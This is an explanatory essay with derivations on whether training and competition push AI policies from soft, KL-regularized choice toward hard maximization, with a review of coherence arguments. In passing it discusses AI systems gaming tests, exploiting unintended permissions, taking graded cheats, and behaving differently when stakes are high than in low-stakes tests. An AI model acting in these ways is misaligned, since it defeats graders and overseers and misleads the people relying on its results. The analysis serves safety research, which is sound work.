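# Whether capability growth and competition push AI systems toward near-deterministic maximization

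## What separates a hard maximizer from a soft policy

An AI system's policy is the rule it follows to choose among actions. A hard maximizer, also known as an arg-max policy, always takes the option that scores highest, however small its lead. A soft policy picks better options more often than worse ones, but a small difference in value shifts its choices only slightly. The distinction matters for AI safety because much of what people fear from capable systems, such as special-casing a test or using a permission that nobody meant to grant, offers a small gain over doing the job as a person would. A hard maximizer takes every such gain it finds, while a soft policy that started from human-like behaviour takes few of them.

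Whether AI systems are drifting from soft policies toward hard ones is an open question. Rising capability, reinforcement learning, competition on benchmarks and customers who want the same good result every time could all push in that direction. Developers push the other way, intentionally or not, when they penalize a model in training for straying from a starting model that imitates human text, or when they leave some randomness in its word choice. Judging this requires exact mathematical definitions of "hard" and "soft".

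### Policies, rewards and entropy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces policies with the example of a thermostat that turns the heater on with probability 1 below 70 °F and otherwise leaves it off. This policy is deterministic because the temperature determines the action. A stochastic policy gives each available action a probability, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s, and the system draws an action according to those probabilities. Language models use a stochastic policy, in which the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and a program draws from that distribution.

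Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, while reward is a number that a training process assigns. A developer chooses the reward, but the trained system may not end up valuing anything like it. The formulas below concern reward in training. They apply to a system's own utilities only if the system chooses by weighing those utilities in the same way.

Bista (2026) explains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the learner in reinforcement learning never sees the correct action, unlike in ordinary supervised training. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The goal is usually to maximize total reward over time, which can conflict with immediate reward. For example, a drone that hovers over a crowd of users collects a lot of reward at first but then runs out of battery. The standard set-up for language models is simpler.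 Lambert notes that a whole reply usually counts as a single action with a single reward, so we can write y for a complete reply and R(y) for its reward, and ignore time.

The usual measure of randomness is entropy. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as the average of −log π(a | s) over the actions the policy picks. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 and a policy that always takes the same action has zero. Some randomness helps while a system is learning because, as Bista points out, an agent that always acts the same way may never find anything better.

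### The hard maximizer and the softmax policy

The hard maximizer puts probability 1 on whichever reply y has the highest reward R(y), as plain reward maximization requires. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if one reply has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces only that reply. Better exploration or a perfect reward function would not change this, because any probability left on any other reply lowers the average reward. They consider this a defect for language models, which should capture a whole distribution of good text, but concede that there is a case for caring only about the single best output in translation or summarization.

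A softmax policy replaces the all-or-nothing choice with

π(y) ∝ exp(R(y)/τ)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and τ, the temperature, sets how soft the policy is. Between two options with a utility gap Δ, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(Δ/τ). Take a gap of 0.01 and a temperature of 0.1. The better option then gets 52.5% of the choices, where a hard maximizer would give it 100%. Shrink the gap to 0.0001 and the softmax policy is practically back at a coin flip, while the hard maximizer is still at 100%. The thermostat has the same kind of cliff: nothing happens between 60 and 69 degrees, and then everything happens at 70.

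The softmax policy does not depend on how the system behaved before training. It gives equal probability to two options with equal reward, even if one is a normal English sentence and the other is something no person would ever write. But language models begin this training from a model that has already learned to imitate text, and the third kind of policy takes that starting point into account.

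### Deriving the KL-regularized policy

Call the starting model the reference policy, π_ref. The developer still rewards good replies but charges for distance from the reference, and the distance is the KL divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training then tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y)·R(y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

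The regularization strength β sets the penalty for moving the model away from its starting point. A large β keeps the model close to that point, and a small β lets the optimizer move it further to increase reward, as Lambert explains.

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives it in four steps by collecting terms.

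1. Put everything under one sum: J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·[log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − R(y)/β].
2. The last two terms in the bracket, taken together, are minus the logarithm of π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β). These products do not add up to 1, so divide them by their total, Z, and call the result π*(y).
3. Substitute π* back in. The objective becomes J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).
4. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. So J is highest when KL(π‖π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

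The optimum is therefore

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, calls this solution classical and proves that it is unique. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier instead and describes it as the base policy exponentially tilted by the reward.

Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the odds:

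π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating. The reference supplies the prior odds, the reward supplies the evidence, and β sets how much a unit of reward counts as evidence. So a reply to which the reference gives zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. Two replies with equal reward keep the odds they had in the reference, at any β. As β shrinks toward zero, the policy approaches a hard maximizer among the replies that the reference could produce.

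The exponential comes from this form of the KL penalty, which is the more common one. KL divergence is not symmetric, and GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the optimum when the two distributions are swapped. That optimum is β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant that exceeds the highest reward by an amount that depends on β. It is not exponential in the reward, but it also concentrates on the best replies when β is small.

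### A gap of 0.01 against odds of 1,000 to 1

Suppose a system can finish a task in the usual way, as a person would, or in an unusual way that earns 0.01 more reward but is 1,000 times less likely under the reference policy. Ratios like that are common between whole replies, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If ten tokens are each half as likely, the reply is 1,024 times less likely.

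At β = 0.1, the evidence factor is exp(0.1), or about 1.1. The odds move from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, so the probability of the unusual way stays at about 0.1%. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000. The odds become 22 to 1 in favour of the unusual way, and the system takes it about 96% of the time. The table adds values in between and shows what a softmax policy with no reference would do at the same temperature.

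| β (or temperature) | Softmax policy, no reference | KL-regularized policy, 1,000 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 0.002 | 99.3% | 13% |
| 0.00145 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 96% |
| 0.0005 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

*Share of choices that go to the option that is better by 0.01.*

The preference flips when the reward gap reaches β·ln(1000), or about 6.9β, because the evidence then cancels the prior. The policy favors its old habit until the gap passes that point, then favors the option with the higher reward. Halving β from 0.002 to 0.001 is enough to raise the unusual option's probability from 13% to 96%. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the same condition in a small simulation with 100 possible tokens. One good answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference, and a better one had a reward of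 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. By the formula, the preference should flip at β ≈ 0.132, and in their runs it did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

The formula describes the best possible policy under the objective, but a real training run may stop well short of it. In the example at β = 0.001, moving from the reference to the optimum raises J by only about 0.003, on a scale where a correct answer typically earns 1. A run with noisy rewards could easily miss a gain that small, particularly when the better option turns up once in a thousand tries. So 96% is best read as the probability that training pushes toward, and how fast a model gets there is an empirical question.

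### Larger stakes work like a smaller β

β and the reward gap appear in the odds formula only as a ratio. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In the example at β = 0.01, a gap of 0.01 leaves the unusual option at 0.27%, but a gap of 0.1 takes it to 96%, and nobody has touched β.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which option a hard maximizer picks, but it can change how random a soft policy is. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced an algorithm that rewards entropy alongside performance, reports this effect on a simulated walking task. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to use the reward signal. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions.

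A fixed β may not keep a system soft. If the system weighs options by its own estimate of what is at stake, it will act much more like a maximizer in the situations it considers important. Low-stakes tests would then provide little evidence of how it acts in those situations.

The argument about perceived stakes is limited in two ways. First, training rewards often sit on a bounded scale, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the gap cannot exceed 1. At β = 0.1, that caps the evidence factor at about 22,000, though at β = 0.001 the cap has 435 digits and is too large to matter. Second, β is a setting of the training process. The finished network contains no β that scales its utilities when it acts, and it may have learned a habit that does not vary with the stakes. The argument therefore also assumes that training has produced something that compares utilities at a roughly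 constant sharpness.

### Randomness is not the same as closeness to the reference

Whether softness works as a safeguard depends on the kind of softness. At 0.1 in the table, the softmax policy takes the unusual option more than half the time, while the KL-regularized policy takes it about one time in 900.

Developers can also combine the two, by adding a bonus for entropy with weight η on top of the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this case as well:

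π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(R(y)/(β+η))

The bonus weakens the effect of the reward, but it also flattens the reference policy, which is what keeps the example system on the usual path. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the prior odds of 1,000 to 1 shrink to about 32 to 1, and the unusual option rises from 0.1% to about 3%. Hardly any of that increase comes from the option being better. The policy has become more random, and a more random policy does more of the things that people rarely do.

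### Three senses of "deterministic"

People call a system deterministic when they mean rather different things.

A system is deterministic in its wording if it produces the same text each time it gets the same input. Entropy measures how far it is from this. The wording can vary for mundane reasons even with all deliberate randomness switched off. Zhang notes that the software that runs a model and the software that trains it give different probabilities at identical parameters, because of quantization (storing numbers at lower precision) and differences in numerical code.

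A system produces the same outcome each time if repeated runs of the same task all succeed or all fail. A coding agent whose code varies randomly between runs still meets this definition if it passes the tests every time.

A hard maximizer responds strongly to a utility gap, so a small change in what an option is worth produces a large change in how often the system picks it. Measuring this response requires varying the gap while holding everything else fixed. In the odds formula, each extra unit of reward adds 1/β to the log odds, and this slope is infinite for a hard maximizer.

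Of the three properties, only the response to the gap in value between options makes a system a maximizer, and a system can have the other two without it. Suppose a model is trained only to imitate the records of a clerk who gives one standard reply 999 times in 1,000. Its entropy is about 0.008 nats, so its wording is nearly deterministic, and its outcomes hardly vary. But if another reply became worth ten times as much, the model would behave as before, because it doesn't choose replies by estimating their worth.

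A trained model can also collapse onto one option when the rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number, mostly 1, which the base model already favoured. With equal rewards, the odds formula predicts that the ratio between the two numbers' probabilities should stay the same as in the reference model. The collapse must therefore reflect either a strong bias in the base model or something in the training process that the formula leaves out.

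Entropy can even rank policies backwards. In the worked example, the policy at β = 0.1 almost never takes the extra 0.01 and has an entropy of about 0.009, while the policy at β = 0.001 takes it 96% of the time and has an entropy of about 0.18. Someone who looked only at randomness would mistake the first policy for the maximizer. Removing the randomness would not make both policies maximizers either. If the developer made each system always take its more likely option, the one trained at β = 0.1 would always pass up the gain, and the one trained at β = 0.001 would always take it.

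## Whether coherence arguments push capable agents toward maximization

The formulas above describe what a training objective rewards. An older argument for maximization doesn't depend on training. According to this argument, any sufficiently capable agent will choose as if it maximized expected utility (the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), because agents that choose in other ways can lose things they want and get nothing in return. An expected-utility maximizer is a hard maximizer, so if the argument is right, systems will stop following soft policies once they are capable enough.

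### How circular preferences cost money

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the coherence argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and will try to approximate rational economic behaviour, unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. His reason, given in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was that an agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximizer can be exploited, losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values.

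The simplest case is a circular preference. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom, which leaves him with the slice he started with and one penny less. In Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean uses three contracts to do the same to a job candidate, charging $20 per swap, so each full cycle costs the candidate $60.

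Trading at inconsistent prices can leave an agent worse off, just as circular preferences can. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 fewer apples than she started with and the same number of oranges, so she is worse off however much she values an orange.

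The general argument then goes like this:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse than an available alternative by its own lights.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not choose such strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will act as expected-utility maximizers.

The link between preferences and expected utility is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. An agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

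- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

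### Grace's weaker claim

Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. He adds that humans may be unable to spot a much more capable machine's remaining lapses, so it would look coherent to them.

Katja Grace defends a more modest conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), a post for the research project AI Impacts. She argues that incoherence creates an incentive to change, which can act on the agent, on its makers, or through the world around it. She imagines an assistant that wants its user to have a gym membership, a better membership, and money, but weighs these differently from one comparison to the next. It ends up giving away the user's money for nothing. Since it also prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to revise how it chooses.

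Grace expects such revisions to leave an agent close to where it started, but less wasteful. An agent that would trade anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about 12 and not start wanting something unrelated.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists roughly what it takes for pressure toward coherence to change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, the realistic loss must be large enough to be worth attention, the prospect of that loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. Makers with power over the agent could detect the incoherence and alter its preferences for it. The page says this pressure may often be too weak to matter. Humans are weak evidence for that. Grace notes that people still violate expected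 utility on the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles, after hundreds of thousands of years of whatever pressure there was.

### Thornley on preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the first premise. Thornley reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers cite for it and found that none establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes no reference to losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity. That leaves money pumps, which are arguments rather than theorems and rest on substantive assumptions about how the agent will respond to the trades.

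Thornley's main target is Completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two $10 pots would make it prefer that pot. But the agent may well still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and Completeness rules it out.

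A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering the album to an agent that can have the egg plus a dollar. The agent has no preference against the album, so it accepts. The trader then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album, and the agent has no preference against that either. If it makes this second trade, it has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley answers that it doesn't have to, because it can follow a rule of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it turned down earlier. It turned down the egg plus a dollar, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley proves that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can work backwards from its later choices. The objection also applies to the arguments for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's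 money pumps for those axioms assume Completeness.

Critics replied that an agent with one such gap is barely distinguishable from an expected-utility maximizer, and that foresight plus a special rule is a lot to assume to drop one axiom. Thornley accepted much of this but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that an agent with many may behave very differently from a maximizer.

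On the question of hard and soft policies, Thornley's example is a stronger objection than the reply suggests. The agent ignores an improvement worth a dollar and loses nothing by its own preferences, whereas a hard maximizer responds to every improvement. But the argument shows only that such agents are possible, and gives no reason to expect training to produce one. The protective rule also requires memory, so a language model that keeps no record between conversations could not apply it across them.

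### Bales on whether immunity is worth having

The philosopher Adam Bales finds fault with both premises. He accepts that money pumps exist for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but observes that nobody has found one for Continuity. The closest case is an agent that pays a penny to escape a 10% risk of some outcome and would pay the same penny to escape a one-in-a-billion risk. This behaviour is strange, but the agent does escape a risk in return for its penny.

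He objects to the second premise because a money pump does no harm until someone knows the agent's preferences, has the right goods to trade and wants to exploit the agent. Such a person usually has easier methods, such as lying. Company boards survive in highly competitive markets even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences: two members out of three may prefer X to Y, a different pair Y to Z, and another pair Z to X.

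Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. The effort spent on making a system's preferences coherent could have gone into making it better at, say, finance. Computing expected utility over a detailed model of the world is intractable. And if an AI with circular preferences builds a coherent successor, the successor can't keep all of those preferences. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The successor might prefer A to C instead and pay to move from C to A, which the original AI considers a waste.

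Defenders of the argument usually weaken it, and Bales is sympathetic to the weaker version. It holds that optimization may bring systems closer to expected-utility maximization, especially in situations they often meet or where people can actually exploit them. This is close to Grace's position, and it means we need to find out how much systems lose by being incoherent.

### Shah on what maximization rules out

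Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to how people use the conclusion. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, he shows that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever action the system would take after a given history and 0 to every other action. By this standard, even a robot that twitches on the floor is a perfect maximizer. So the fact that an agent maximizes expected utility does not imply that it pursues goals in any worrying sense.

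Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any behaviour out, and that what an agent actually wants matters, as well as what an observer could pretend it wants. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

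In the comments, Shah and Grace found that they mostly agreed. Both think an agent that already has goals in a weak sense has some reason to pursue them more consistently, though neither knows how strong that reason is. Shah was objecting to the idea that intelligence alone gives an agent goals. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, was less satisfied. In a comment on Grace's post, he compared utility to the health points of a character in a game. One can prove theorems about health points, and they are related to health, but a doctor who designed an artificial liver to maximize them would go wrong.

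Other defenders of the coherence argument answer Shah by pointing to training. A developer who grades an AI on outcomes will weed out strategies that run in circles, and an exotic taste for running in circles would not survive the process. This seems right, but it makes the conclusion depend on what developers grade. Grading can only remove waste that shows up in the grades, so a great deal depends on how much utility a soft policy wastes. (How coherent the preferences of present language models are is a separate, empirical question.)

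### Whether a softmax chooser is incoherent

A softmax chooser can have coherent preferences. It assigns a utility to every option, so its ranking is complete and has no cycles. Because its choices are noisy, it sometimes picks an option it values less, and so gives up some utility without violating any axiom about preferences.

Thornley's test distinguishes agents with preferential gaps from other agents by adding a small bonus to one of two equally good options. If the bonus is 0.01, a hard maximizer always chooses the improved option and a softmax chooser becomes slightly more likely to choose it, but an agent with a preferential gap may not change its behavior at all.

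A trader can still make money from a softmax chooser. Suppose utility is measured in dollars, β is $0.10, and the trader offers to swap the agent's slice of pizza for an identical one at a price of one cent. A hard maximizer always refuses. The softmax chooser accepts 47.5% of the time and loses about half a cent per offer on average. This meets Omohundro's definition of exploitation, although a loss is not guaranteed on any single offer.

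The KL-regularized policy can also be read as the choice of an agent that cares about the whole training objective, including the KL penalty, and so values staying close to the reference policy. Such an agent would forgo nothing by its own standards, but it would violate Independence. Suppose two options, A and B, have equal reward and equal probability under the reference policy. Always choosing A incurs a penalty of β·ln 2, or about 0.69β, while tossing a fair coin between A and B incurs none, so the agent prefers the coin. If each of these choices is then mixed half-and-half with B, the coin becomes a 25/75 split between A and B, with a penalty of about 0.13β, and always choosing A becomes a fair coin, with no penalty. The agent's preference reverses, which Independence forbids.

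A forgetful agent of this kind would also be a money pump. After each toss, it would be left with one option and would pay up to 0.69β to toss the coin again. An agent that remembered tossing the coin would have no reason to pay. But a trained model need not value the penalty at all.

### The price of softness

So softness costs utility, and for two options with equal prior weight the amount is easy to work out. By the odds formula, the agent picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ/β)), where Δ is the utility gap. It loses Δ whenever it does so. The expected loss per decision is

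L = Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/β))

With x = Δ/β, the loss is L = β·x/(1 + eˣ). Setting the derivative to zero gives (x − 1)·eˣ = 1, so the loss is largest at x ≈ 1.28. The agent therefore loses at most about 0.28β on average, whatever the size of the gap. The table compares the loss at β = 0.1 with that of an agent that chooses by coin toss.

| Utility gap | Chance of picking the worse option | Expected loss, softmax | Expected loss, coin toss |
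|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.8% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 47.5% | 0.0048 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 0.027 | 0.05 |
| 0.128 | 21.8% | 0.028 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.67% | 0.0033 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.00005 | 0.5 |

When the gap is tiny, the agent errs almost half the time but loses little with each error, and when the gap is large, it hardly ever errs. The agent therefore loses the most on average at gaps in between, slightly larger than β. The same formula gives what the trader offering pointless swaps earns on average. The trader would do best to charge about 13 cents per swap, which would earn 2.8 cents per offer.

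Selection for performance therefore acts strongly against agents that ignore large gaps but barely against those that ignore tiny ones. This pressure also weakens as β falls. At β = 0.1, further sharpening can gain at most 0.028 per two-way decision, and at β = 0.001 it can gain at most 0.00028. Exploitation arguments give a reason for β to be small compared with the gaps that matter, but the reason to reduce it further becomes negligible as it approaches zero. These figures also count only the losses from randomness, which is sometimes useful, for example against an opponent who is trying to predict the agent.

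The loss can be larger when the reference policy favours the worse option than when it weights both options equally. If it favours the worse option by 1,000 to 1, as in the earlier example of the unusual way to finish a task, the same calculation gives a maximum loss of about 4.4β, which occurs when the gap is about 5.4β. With β = 0.1, the maximum loss is about 0.44, nearly half the usual reward for a correct answer.

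For any number of options, a looser limit is that the KL-regularized policy loses at most β·ln(1/p) in reward compared with always picking the best option, where p is that option's probability under the reference. This follows because the KL-regularized policy does at least as well on reward minus the KL penalty, and always picking the best option incurs a penalty of β·ln(1/p). The rarer the best option is in human-like behaviour, the more utility the soft policy may give up. This is a problem for safety, because the same strong prior that keeps the system from pursuing small gains through strange options also makes it lose more utility when a strange option is much better.

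### When small losses add up

If the agent faces the gap of 0.01 a thousand times at β = 0.1, it loses about 4.75 in total, nearly half of the 10 it could have gained by always choosing the better option. But the rewards from everything else it does have also grown a thousandfold, so the proportion of reward it loses to softness is the same as before, and adding up the losses doesn't by itself change the conclusion.

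Repetition makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose a softmax chooser and a hard maximizer are compared by their total scores, and each decision carries as much noise as a pass/fail test with even odds. The difference between the totals grows in proportion to the number of decisions, N, while the noise grows only with the square root of N. The difference equals the noise when N = 1/(2L²), where L is the softmax chooser's average loss per decision. With two options and a softmax temperature of 0.1, this takes about 700 decisions if the options differ in value by 0.1, about 22,000 if they differ by 0.01, and about 2 million if they differ by 0.001. A developer with a few hundred test questions would not notice the effect of the smaller gaps, but millions of graded attempts in training might reveal it.

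Losses can also compound, so ignoring even small differences between options would be ruinous in some kinds of competition. If the utility at stake is a rate of growth, as with an investor who reinvests returns, an agent that ignores gaps of 0.001 falls behind by 0.0005 per decision. After 10,000 decisions, it has less than 1% of what a rival that acts on those gaps has.

Long tasks in which any wrong step is fatal put less pressure on β than one might expect. The gap in value between the right and wrong step is then close to 1, and at β = 0.1 the agent errs about once in 22,000 steps. It fails 0.5% of tasks with 100 steps, but 36% of tasks with 10,000. To keep failures at 1%, β must be about 0.11 for 100 steps, 0.072 for 10,000 and 0.054 for a million, so making the task ten thousand times longer only requires roughly halving β. An agent reliable enough for a million-step task can still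 be close to indifferent about tiny gains. At β = 0.054, it takes an advantage of 0.01 just 55% of the time if the two options have equal prior weight.

That result assumes that the agent makes each choice separately. If it instead chooses between rules, such as "always take the extra 0.01" and "never take it", it compares their total gains. Over a thousand decisions the rules differ by 10, and at β = 0.1 a softmax chooser will practically always pick the first. Developers do something similar when they compare two models by total score, because each total reflects the model's habits over many decisions. This selects for the habit of taking small gains only if those gains count toward the score and the test is long enough to show them.

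## When randomness is the better policy

The losses calculated above assume that the agent knows at no cost which option is better, that its reward is correct, that nobody is trying to predict it, and that one agent's luck has nothing to do with another's. If any one of these assumptions fails, a soft policy can do better than a hard maximizer. (Randomness also helps a system explore during training, which is a separate matter.)

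### When thinking is expensive

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) give the example of an antelope choosing which way to flee. If the antelope compared every escape route, the predator would eat it first. They therefore model a decision-maker that starts with a prior, the probabilities with which it would act without thinking, and is penalized for moving away from those probabilities.

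They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on how probable the remaining ones were, that rarer ones cost more, and that two steps of narrowing cost the same as one step that achieves both. Only a logarithm has these properties, so settling on an option with prior probability p costs −β·ln p. At β = 0.1, this comes to 0.069 for an option with a prior of one half and 0.69 for an option with a prior of 1 in 1,000. The average cost of changing the whole policy is β times the KL divergence from the prior. The best policy is therefore the same exponential formula as for the KL-regularized policy, with the prior in place of the reference. (Ortega and Braun use the letter β for the inverse of this quantity.)

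In this model, β is the price of computation. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) describes the two extremes as an agent that can't process information and acts on its prior, and a perfectly rational agent. The agent doesn't have to calculate the trade-off itself. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee point out in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) that an agent whose planning is cut short looks from the outside as if it were optimizing utility minus information cost.

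*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes a simple procedure that produces such choices. The agent draws an option from its prior and accepts it with probability exp((R − R_max)/β), where R is the option's reward and R_max is the highest reward available. Otherwise, it draws again. In the earlier example, the unusual way to finish a task has a reward 0.01 higher than the usual way but is 1,000 times less likely under the prior. At β = 0.1, the agent accepts the usual way 90% of the time it comes up and needs 1.1 draws on average. At β = 0.001, it accepts the usual way only once in 22,000 times, so it needs about 960 draws on average and ends up with the unusual way 96% of the time. A hard maximizer would need about 1,000 draws.

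An agent that is soft only because comparing options takes a lot of computation will become a maximizer as those comparisons become easier to run. This model is therefore at least as much an argument for hard maximization in capable systems as against it. Randomness would disappear first from easy choices, but some may survive if more capable systems also take on harder problems, where comparing the options still takes a lot of computation.

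### When information is expensive

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, reach almost the same formula for an agent that doesn't know what its options are worth. In one example, a commuter choosing between a red bus, a blue bus and a train can check the schedule or ask other people before deciding. The commuter may ask about anything, but each unit by which the answers reduce uncertainty, measured as entropy, lowers the commuter's payoff by λ. This is roughly a loss of λ per yes-or-no question.

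They prove that if λ is positive, the best strategy chooses option i with probability proportional to P_i·exp(v_i/λ), where v_i is the option's true payoff and P_i is the probability of choosing it before learning anything. If λ is zero, the agent always chooses the best option, and its prior beliefs no longer matter.

Suppose the agent knows that one of two options is worth 0.01 more but has no idea which. A blind guess loses 0.005 on average. At λ = 0.1, finding out for certain would subtract about 0.069 from the agent's payoff, or 14 times what it would save. The agent does best to gather only enough information to raise its chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 52.5%, which subtracts about 0.0001. At λ = 0.001, certainty would subtract only 0.0007, so the agent gathers nearly all the information and chooses correctly more than 99.99% of the time.

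Once it has its hint, this agent always takes the option with the highest expected payoff, so its choices vary only because its hints are noisy. It is a hard maximizer, although an observer who recorded only its choices and the true payoffs would see a soft policy. This kind of variation does not stop the agent from pursuing a gain it already knows about.

Matějka and McKay show that the randomness also shrinks when more is at stake, because looking more carefully is then worthwhile. The exact softmax shape depends on measuring the cost of information by entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other cost functions lead to other choice rules.

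Both models describe decision-makers in general, so applying them to AI products is an inference. If they do apply, a language model that answers immediately resembles the agent with limited computation, while one that reasons at length or looks things up resembles the agent with ample computation. More reasoning would then make a language model more sensitive to small differences in value, if it chooses by value at all.

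### When the reward may be wrong

An agent may know which option scores highest and still have reason to doubt the score. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, imagine an adversary who changes the reward to hurt the agent but incurs a penalty for straying from the original. They prove that the agent's best score with a regularization penalty equals the outcome of this contest. The policy that earns this score is also optimal for the adversary's changed reward. Their proof covers entropy bonuses and many other penalties.

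Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out how large the changes can be. Let D(y) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for reply y, with a negative D(y) for an increase. Under a KL penalty, the agent is protected against every set of changes that satisfies

Σ π_ref(y)·exp(D(y)/β) ≤ 1

"Protected" means that the agent's average reward after the changes is at least J, the original reward minus the KL penalty. The adversary must raise some rewards to lower others, because if it lowered every reward, each term would exceed the probability it started from and the sum would exceed 1. The cut to a single reply's reward is limited to β·ln(1/π_ref(y)), and the adversary can approach that limit only by raising all other rewards enormously.

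With two options whose rewards are 1 and 0.9, equal probability under the reference, and β = 0.1, the soft policy chooses the better option 73% of the time. The adversary's most damaging change lowers the better reward by 0.038 and raises the other by 0.062. Both rewards are then 0.962, so the soft policy is guaranteed at least that much. Against a hard maximizer, the adversary can cut the better reward by almost 0.069, which leaves 0.931. Compared with the hard maximizer, the soft policy therefore earns 0.027 less if the reward is right and 0.031 more in the worst case.

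The protection shrinks as β gets smaller. At β = 0.001, the largest cut to either of these options is about 0.0007. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a small grid that earns 5 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. Under weak regularization, the agent behaved almost deterministically and could withstand only small changes to the reward.

Real grading errors can be much larger than that. Suppose a grader awards a full point to a cheat that is worth nothing, and grades everything else correctly. This error lies outside the protected set, since no increase offsets the cut. By the same mathematics, the guaranteed reward then drops below J by at most β·ln(1 − p + p·exp(1/β)), where p is the cheat's probability under the reference. If p is 1 in 1,000, this limit is 0.31 at β = 0.1 but 0.99 at β = 0.001, which makes the guarantee practically worthless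 at the smaller value.

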